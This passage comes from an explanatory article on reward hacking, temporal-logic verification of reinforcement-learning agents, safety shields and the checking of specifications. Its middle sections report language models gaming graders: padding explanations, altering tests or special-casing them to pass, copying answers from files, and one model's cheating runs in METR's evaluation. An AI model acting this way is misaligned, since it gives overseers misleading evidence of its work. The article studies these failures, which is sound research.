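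They prove two more limits that matter for checking an agent. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. And no reward can distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. If fires never happen in the training environment, a robot that would block the fire exit has the same value as one that would keep it clear.

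### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

In practice designers rarely know the true reward, so they use a proxy and hope that a higher proxy reward means a better result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this hope is guaranteed. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

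J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen. The proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

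Equal weights can fail too. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 1 to 0.9, even though the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1.

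A theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, then

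J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Each reward function therefore has an arrow that shows which change in these counts raises its value fastest. Let the arrows for the two rewards be u and v, within the space of changes that policies can produce. If neither arrow is zero and there is an angle θ between them, consider a small change in the direction

w = u/|u| − v/|v|.

Per unit of w, the first value rises by |u|(1 − cos θ) and the second falls by |v|(1 − cos θ). Because the set is open, a policy with slightly different probabilities can make this change, which is an improvement under the first reward but not under the second. The only exceptions are θ = 0, where the two rewards rank policies identically, and an arrow of length zero, where one reward gives every policy the same value.

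Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because those policies also include an open set. Allowing only nearly deterministic policies does not help either. The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as it is when an agent in a finite MDP never randomises. As long as at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every reward function then forms an unhackable pair with at least one other that ranks the policies differently and does not value them all equally. But most modern training methods adjust probabilities by small amounts, so the theorem covers the sets of policies they work with.

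Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A pair counts as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only about a policy that training would never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and so would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward. A hackable proxy can still be usable if training avoids the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

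*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking, which compares the trained policy with a base policy that people already use, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is closer to people's practical concerns, since a policy that isn't optimal can still be an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. An agent that avoids such hacking can still be bad if the base policy is bad.

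### What happens when agents train on flawed rewards

In a well-known early case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points for collecting power-ups, so it learned to circle and collect them instead of following the course. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them.

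Developers now train language models with automatic graders, such as a set of tests that new code must pass. The true reward is usually unavailable, so a rising score may mean that the model is doing better work or just exploiting the grader more effectively. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate the true reward for every answer. A program checks ten features of a request, such as the user's role, and allows or blocks it. A language model with about 4 billion parameters must then explain the decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

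One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features settle a case and the model cites those and five others. This grader gives full marks. The true reward combines precision, here 3/8, with recall, here 1, into

2 × (3/8 × 1) / (3/8 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 with this grader, but its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations. Training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average over two runs. A grader that checked only the decision caused less harm, but the model learned almost nothing from it. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards were all equal and gave the model no learning signal.

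Another grader did not distinguish between certain similar features, yet training with it raised the true reward to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. This grader doesn't rank answers exactly as the true reward does, so by the theorem it is hackable, but the model did not learn to exploit it in a harmful way. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the padding-prone grader ten times, with variations in the model, software and settings. Training with this grader did worse than training with the exact reward in every run, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, although the size of the harm varied. The models were small and the task unusual, so the experiment is better evidence that padding can happen than of how much harm it would do elsewhere.

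A pass/fail grader gives the same reward to a correct answer and to one that cheats successfully, so whichever kind the training updates happen to reinforce more becomes more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours the answers that cheat.

### Two specifications in conflict

The faulty tests in the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited were accidental. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced faults deliberately in *ImpossibleBench* to see what models do when the tests contradict a task's written description. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, for example requiring f(2) = 5 when the description implies f(2) = 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. Any program that passed the tests must have violated the description, which they had told the models to prioritize.

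GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large codebases, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained problems. Models passed by altering the tests or by writing code that treated the tests as special cases.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told models to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser wording to 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report any faulty test. Both GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt left out the demand to pass the tests, so contradictory instructions do not fully explain the high rates. Under the strictest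 prompt, o3's rate was 33%. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task to a person cut its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

Models also take shortcuts when a legitimate solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip required work or find the answer in files they did not need. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. Developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the models' later training also differed in other ways. Closing off the shortcuts cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the models completed.

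Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, because a run can be correct and still use an exploit. A model that copies the right answer from a grader's file meets a specification for the output but violates one for how to produce it. People often want the model to meet both, since they need it to solve later problems that have no file to copy from.

Models may still look for a shortcut after it has been removed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on hard coding problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where answers did leak. This is plausible, but tests of finished models cannot show where a habit came from.

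More training on the same reward may not help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Leading models, with no training on these worlds, earned high visible rewards but failed the hidden objective in several of them. During training, smaller models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on a rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one. In one world, a model that seemed to behave safely had misunderstood the environment, so even a good score on the hidden objective was weak evidence of a safe policy.

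### One set of runs and three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

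METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR's estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
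| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model did the same things in all three cases, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest because each row applies a different specification of success. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, measures how often the model completes tasks in the permitted way. This may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the grader to accept its work. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that were important for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

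METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. More runs would narrow the intervals, but which row to use would still depend on what the figure is for. A company deciding whether to trust the model with its code has reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried needs to know about abilities that the first row may not reflect.

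### Rewards learned from people

Designers who cannot write a suitable reward can try to infer one. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward that would make a person's observed actions optimal. The algorithm needs further assumptions because the actions alone cannot determine the reward. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal.

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare two answers. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to predict the choices. A common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

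P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If people choose A 73% of the time, the scores should differ by ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model is an inferred specification. Nobody wrote down what makes an answer good, so the network generalises from people's comparisons of answers. It is also a supervised model, so developers can measure how often it predicts human choices held out of training. But the comparisons reflect only what people noticed. In 2017, a robot learning to grasp an object from human feedback placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model rewarded it for doing so.

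Training also changes which answers the reward model has to score. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores almost all of them perfectly. One answer in a thousand has a quality of 0 but contains something that makes the reward model score it 2. If developers test the reward model on random pairs of answers, it picks the better one about 99.8% of the time. Now suppose a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

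| Answers generated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Quality improves at first because the system has more good answers to choose from. It then falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a flawed answer that scores higher than all the others. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Work from 2022 and 2023, cited in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found that stronger optimisation and more capable models can widen the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

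Some developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and use a language model to judge which criteria an answer meets. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for listing side effects. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 8 out of 10. People can read and dispute such a rubric, which they cannot do with the weights of a reward model. But the judge is still a learned model, so its soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed" (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026).

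Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, this judge had agreed with the panel on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, so its accuracy was a poor predictor of this rise. The medical model's score on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The panel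 can also be wrong, although it agreed with human graders about as well as they typically agree with one another.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher, while models that judged overall quality without the rubric rated the answers from before training higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric like the medical example gives credit for including the right points and deducts nothing for adding false ones. In Boehm's terms, a weak judge causes a verification failure, and a poor rubric causes a validation failure.

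Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

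## Can a reinforcement learning agent be proved to meet a logical requirement?

To validate a policy, people need a requirement that does not come from the reward. They can write one in temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time. If they know how the environment works, they can often prove that a policy meets the requirement. If the agent has to learn how the environment works by trial and error, no learning method can guarantee good results for requirements that cover unlimited time.

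### Always and eventually

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, judges one run of a system at a time. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the danger zone", and adds operators for time:

- G a means that a is true at every step from now on ("always");
- F a means that a is true now or at some later step ("eventually");
- X a means that a is true at the next step;
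- a U b means that b eventually becomes true, and a stays true until then.

The requirement "never enter the danger zone" is written G ¬danger, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually reach the goal" is written F goal. The operators can be combined. For example, F G up requires a robot to swing a pendulum upright at some point and keep it there.

G ¬danger is a safety property. If a run violates it, the violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. F goal is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. A robot that has wandered for a year without reaching the goal might still get there, so no recording of a run, however long, can show that F goal has been violated.

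Each run either satisfies a formula or violates it. Because actions can have random outcomes, people judge a policy by the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

### Checking a policy in a known environment

If developers know every state and probability in a Markov decision process, they can calculate this figure exactly. Suppose a robot has to pass the top of a staircase. Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, leaves the robot where it is 8% of the time, and sends it down the stairs 2% of the time. If x is the probability that it ever falls there, then

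x = 0.02 + 0.08x,

so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. A larger model has one such equation for each state. Programs called probabilistic model checkers build and solve these equations. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give a tutorial on one of them, Storm, which can also handle models that give a range for each probability instead of an exact value.

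*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC applies Storm to a learned policy. The tool begins at the starting state, gets the policy's action, adds every state the action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It can handle a large network because it uses only the policy's outputs, but the number of reachable states can be too large. For example, a robot described by ten readings with ten possible values each could have ten billion states. Storm can also calculate the best probability any policy could achieve, which lets developers tell a poor policy from an impossible task.

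The method works when the policy's action depends only on the current state. A recurrent network's action also depends on its memory, a set of continuous values carried from step to step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that existing methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies, because they rely on strong assumptions or become too slow as the memory grows.

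### Why trial and error cannot establish "always"

Reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody knows the probabilities. If an agent fails at each step with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it stays safe for n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The agent satisfies G safe with probability 1 if p is 0, but with probability 0 if p is one in a million, because (1 − p)ⁿ then shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

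But even if p is one in a million, the agent has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 trial steps without a failure. A trial without failures therefore does little to show which of the two cases applies. If the requirement covers only 1,000 steps, the agent meets it with probability 100% in one case and 99.9% in the other, so confusing them hardly matters.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this difficulty is general. They consider a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trial steps needed may depend on δ, ε, the formula, and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. A learning algorithm can offer this guarantee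 in every environment only if the formula is finitary, meaning that whether a run satisfies it can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "Stay safe for 100 steps" is finitary, but G safe and F goal are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that look identical until a rare event occurs. For example, two rooms might each have two levers. In the first room, each pull of the left lever opens the exit with probability p, each pull of the right lever opens a trapdoor with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second room, the levers are swapped. An agent that always pulls the exit lever gets out with probability 1, while one that always pulls the trapdoor lever falls with probability 1.

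Until something opens, the agent has no evidence about which building it is in, and no policy is close to optimal in both. Its chance of settling on a bad policy is therefore at least 50% in one of the buildings. N pulls pass without anything opening with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so keeping the overall risk of a bad policy below δ requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 5% and p at one in a million, N is about 2.3 million. N grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number of pulls chosen in advance is enough for every building. The same argument applies to "eventually reach the exit" and "never fall through the trapdoor".

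Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on an environment like this one, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

A discounted reward avoids the problem because distant steps count for little. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call a specification robust if the best policy in a slightly inaccurate model is always nearly the best in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety requirements are not. Suppose one machine never fails, another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, and a model swaps the two. No probability in the model is wrong by more than one in a million, but a robot that uses the model to choose a machine will always use the second one and eventually fail.

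### Ways round the limit

Developers can still get a guarantee if they know something about the environment. For example, if no possible outcome of an action has a probability below 1%, an outcome that has not appeared in 300 attempts is probably impossible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a different quantity, the time a run takes to show the behaviour it will keep repeating. However, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that such quantities are typically unknown. Its algorithm, for requirements of the form F goal, eventually produces only optimal policies, but nobody can bound how long that takes without knowing more about the environment.

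Another option is to drop "always" and require safety for a fixed period. This loses little in practice, since every robot has a limited working life. The theorem makes such guarantees possible, but obtaining them can still require a lot of testing. By the rule of three, developers who rely on testing alone would need to observe 60 ten-year working lives without a failure to show that a robot has less than a 5% chance of failing during one.

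### Turning formulas into rewards

Many researchers translate a formula into a reward so that they can use ordinary learning algorithms. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation into discounted rewards works for every environment, even for requirements as simple as F goal.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. A slow route always reaches the goal in 30 steps, and a fast route takes 2 steps but fails half the time. The expected discounted reward is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04 for the slow route and 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41 for the fast one, so the robot learns the fast route. With a discount factor of 0.99, it learns the slow route, because the values become 0.74 for the slow route and 0.49 for the fast one. But if the slow route takes 300 steps, its value is only 0.05, and the robot learns the fast route again. Choosing a suitable discount factor therefore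 requires knowing how long the routes take.

Average reward over an unlimited run works better. When the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step after it first reaches the goal, its long-run average is 1 if it ever gets there and 0 if it does not. This requires a reward with a memory, called a reward machine, to record whether the robot has reached the goal.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and $\omega$-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why memory matters with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits can both end up staying on the same stretch of road forever, so without memory they get the same average reward. A reward machine that counts visits can distinguish them. The paper proves that suitable reward machines exist for every LTL formula, which settled a question Alur and colleagues had left open. It also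 proves that an algorithm can learn the best policy this way in the limit. Average rewards have no PAC guarantee either, so the translation does not remove the limitation that Yang and colleagues found.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Engineers can put a separate program, called a shield, around a learned policy instead of proving that the policy is safe. The shield blocks actions that would lead the agent to violate the requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

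Suppose a robot is d metres from the edge of a staircase and moving towards it at v metres per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and then it moves at the new speed. If it brakes as hard as it can, it travels another

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

metres before stopping. It can therefore avoid the edge only if d > v(v − 1)/2. At a distance of 5 and a speed of 2, the robot might choose to accelerate. That would take it to a distance of 2 at a speed of 3, where it needs more than 3 metres to stop. The shield blocks the action, although the robot would not fall until the following step. If the robot keeps its speed, it reaches a distance of 3, from which it can still stop, so the shield allows it.

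The proof applies to any policy, including a large neural network that nobody understands and an agent that is still learning. But it depends on the robot's brakes working as the model describes. If the floor is wet and braking has no effect for the next two steps, the robot goes from 3 metres from the edge to 1 metre and then over it, even though the shield worked as designed. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, notes that the guarantee also lasts only as long as the shield stays in use.

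Engineers need to model only the parts that affect safety, but even these are seldom known in practice, according to Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield uses a range for each probability, which developers can estimate from samples, and guarantees a chosen level of safety even for the worst values in the range. It also permits every policy that meets this guarantee.

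Ranges do not remove the learning limit. After 100,000 attempts without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.003% per step. In the worst case, the agent has a 3% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to fail in an unlimited run.

Liveness is harder to enforce, because waiting one more step never violates "eventually recharge". *Follow the STARs* (2025) develops shields for a class of requirements that includes all of LTL. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a logic with time limits, which can require a robot to recharge at regular intervals or visit a moving target by a deadline. Its method enforces these tasks throughout learning, but has been demonstrated only in simulation.

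Software for building shields is still scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Tempest as the only known tool available for environments with random outcomes, and connects it to a popular collection of small grid worlds.

### Certificates for neural controllers

Model checkers need a list of states, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, engineers can look for a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In one common form, it must meet three conditions:

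- B is negative in every starting state;
- B is zero or positive in every unsafe state;
- if B is negative now, it is negative after the next step.

The system then starts where B is negative and can never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. The stopping distance provides a certificate for the robot near the stairs:

B(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d.

When the robot brakes, its new speed is v − 1 and its new distance is d − (v − 1), so the new value of B is

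(v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − d + (v − 1) = v(v − 1)/2 − d.

This is the same as before, so a robot that can stop in time can still do so if it brakes. To certify a neural controller, a verifier has to prove the third condition for the action the network chooses in each state. Like the properties proved for supervised networks, this condition concerns the network's outputs over a region of inputs, but it also involves a model of how the robot moves.

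Researchers usually cannot guess B, so they train a second network to represent it. A solver then searches for states that violate the conditions, and they can use any counterexample to improve the network. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most such methods assume full knowledge of the system and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

A Lyapunov function can prove progress in a similar way. Its value is never negative, and for this purpose it must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the value starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 at each step before the goal, the system reaches it within 20 steps.

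Two 2026 papers extend these methods. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train controllers and certificates together for groups of robots and lines of vehicles, and can reuse them in other groups with the same structure. Their guarantee allows for some error in the model. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses a related certificate, which can help a controller follow a changing path, together with tools that bound a network's outputs.

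### A racing car in a real hallway

A test with a small autonomous racing car shows what can happen when the environment model is wrong. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer the car around right-angled turns in a hallway, using distances measured by LiDAR, a laser-based sensor. The requirement was that the car stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a range 20 centimetres wide.

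The verifier could handle about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 beams. Only about 10% of the verification time went on the network, and the rest went on the model of the car and its sensor. The researchers used two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and completed a proof for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 beams. They then drove the car ten times with each network in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the proof.

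| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two DDPG networks that had a proof crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the ordinary hallway. In the model, each beam measures the distance to the wall it hits, but a shiny surface can deflect a beam so that the sensor detects no wall. The researchers produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the turn. They could not train a network to handle the missing beams.

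Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was correlated with safe driving when the hallway resembled the model. But networks without a proof did about as well in that hallway, with 45 safe runs out of 50 compared with 64 out of 70 for the proved networks, so a network without a proof may still be safe. The choice of learning algorithm made more difference there than the proof did, although ten runs per network is a small sample.

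One response is to improve the model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used recorded scans from the car to train a model of the sensor's noise and a filter to remove the worst of it, then verified the system again. The new proof covers more realistic readings, but it relies on a noise model that developers can only check against data.

Engineers can also check the model's assumptions while the system is running. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits the assumptions behind a proof into parts that separate monitors can check, then combines the monitors' confidence into one figure. Under the paper's conditions, this also gives a bound on the chance that the system is safe. On the racing car, a monitor could check whether each scan looks like a hallway with solid walls. If a scan did not, the car would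 need a fallback that does not rely on that assumption, such as stopping. These monitors check only assumptions that somebody has written down. Proposals to prove advanced AI safe in a mathematical model of the world likewise depend on the model's assumptions.

### Logic compared with reward

Logic is better suited to strict rules and the order of events. "Do not enter the ward until you have been disinfected" can be written as a short formula, and people can check whether a policy satisfies it without knowing how the agent learned. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including linear temporal logic (LTL) and several kinds of reward, by what each can express. It warns that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward, despite its limits.

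Rewards are better suited to trade-offs than logical requirements are. A robot that delivers a parcel in a minute and one that takes a year both satisfy F delivered. A deadline would rule out the year-long delivery, but with no preference among deliveries that meet it. A reward can favour faster deliveries by subtracting a point for every minute. Engineers can combine rewards with logical requirements by letting an agent maximise a reward while a shield enforces the strict rules.

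People can forget to state a requirement whether they write it as a logical formula or as a reward. A robot that never moves satisfies G ¬danger, just as the program that returned an empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Someone also has to decide which states count as dangerous. Yang and colleagues represent this decision as a labelling function, which takes a state and gives the truth value of each basic statement in the formula. In a grid world, the function can be a list of dangerous squares, but for a car with a camera it has to determine whether an image shows a pedestrian. A reward that penalises the car for hitting pedestrians depends on the same judgement.

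## How can a specification itself be checked?

A verifier takes its specification as given, so people have to find mistakes in the specification some other way. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the intended behaviour exists only in the user's head. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want one copy of each number, [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that occur once, [1, 3, 4]. Both readings have an exact formal specification, and no computation can determine which one the user meant.

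### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification's quality. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. (Logicians use both words in other senses.) Developers can estimate both from a set T of tests, each consisting of an input i and its correct output o:

- S is sound on T if it accepts every pair (i, o) in T.
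- To measure completeness, developers replace each o with altered outputs o′ and count the share of altered pairs that S rejects.

Neither measure needs a program, so developers can test a specification before anyone writes code for it.

One of Lahiri's examples is a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists, a and b. GPT-4 wrote it and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It has two clauses:

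- if x is in the result, then x is in both a and b;
- no value occurs twice in the result.

If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The table shows which outputs the specification accepts as written, and which it accepts if the first clause says "if and only if" instead of "if".

| Output | With "if" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | accepted | accepted |
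| [2, 3, 4] | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejected | rejected |
| [2] | accepted | rejected |
| [ ] | accepted | rejected |

Both versions are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, and the corrected version rejects all four. The experts had missed the same kind of gap that let an empty list count as sorted. In the full evaluation, the automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human labellers had missed.

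Both measures depend on the choice of tests. If someone added a clause requiring the result to be shorter than `a`, the specification would still pass the test above, but it would reject the correct answer when both lists are [1, 2]. A low completeness score can also be misleading. The corrected specification accepts [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the user cares about order.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" makes clear that the result should not repeat values. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark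 problems, but it suggests that people can settle some questions about a specification without reading formal notation.

### How good are specifications written by language models?

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, use similar tests to repair specifications automatically. Their system, VeriSpecGen, splits a description into small requirements and writes tests for each. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element in a list, and a rule for ties makes 1 the correct answer for [1, 2]. A specification that omits this rule also accepts 2, so the test that checks whether 2 is rejected fails. VeriSpecGen has linked that test to the rule for ties, so it can identify which clause to rewrite. Using Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications.

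The expected outputs for those tests come from a reference program, which a language model may have written. If that program implements the description incorrectly, revising a correct specification to pass the tests can introduce the same mistake.

*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. In CLEVER, a model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. This is a strict test if the reference is correct and the problem description has only one reading. If the description is ambiguous, two reasonable specifications can differ in meaning, and then nobody can prove them equivalent.

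The reference specifications in benchmarks contain errors. Proofs and Intuitions (2026), a blog on program verification, describes looking for weak specifications with property-based testing, which tries a property on many generated cases. In leading benchmarks, 10% of the specifications left out something they should have required. Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark whose creators reviewed their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and a further sixth were poor translations of the task.

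### Translating a specification back into English

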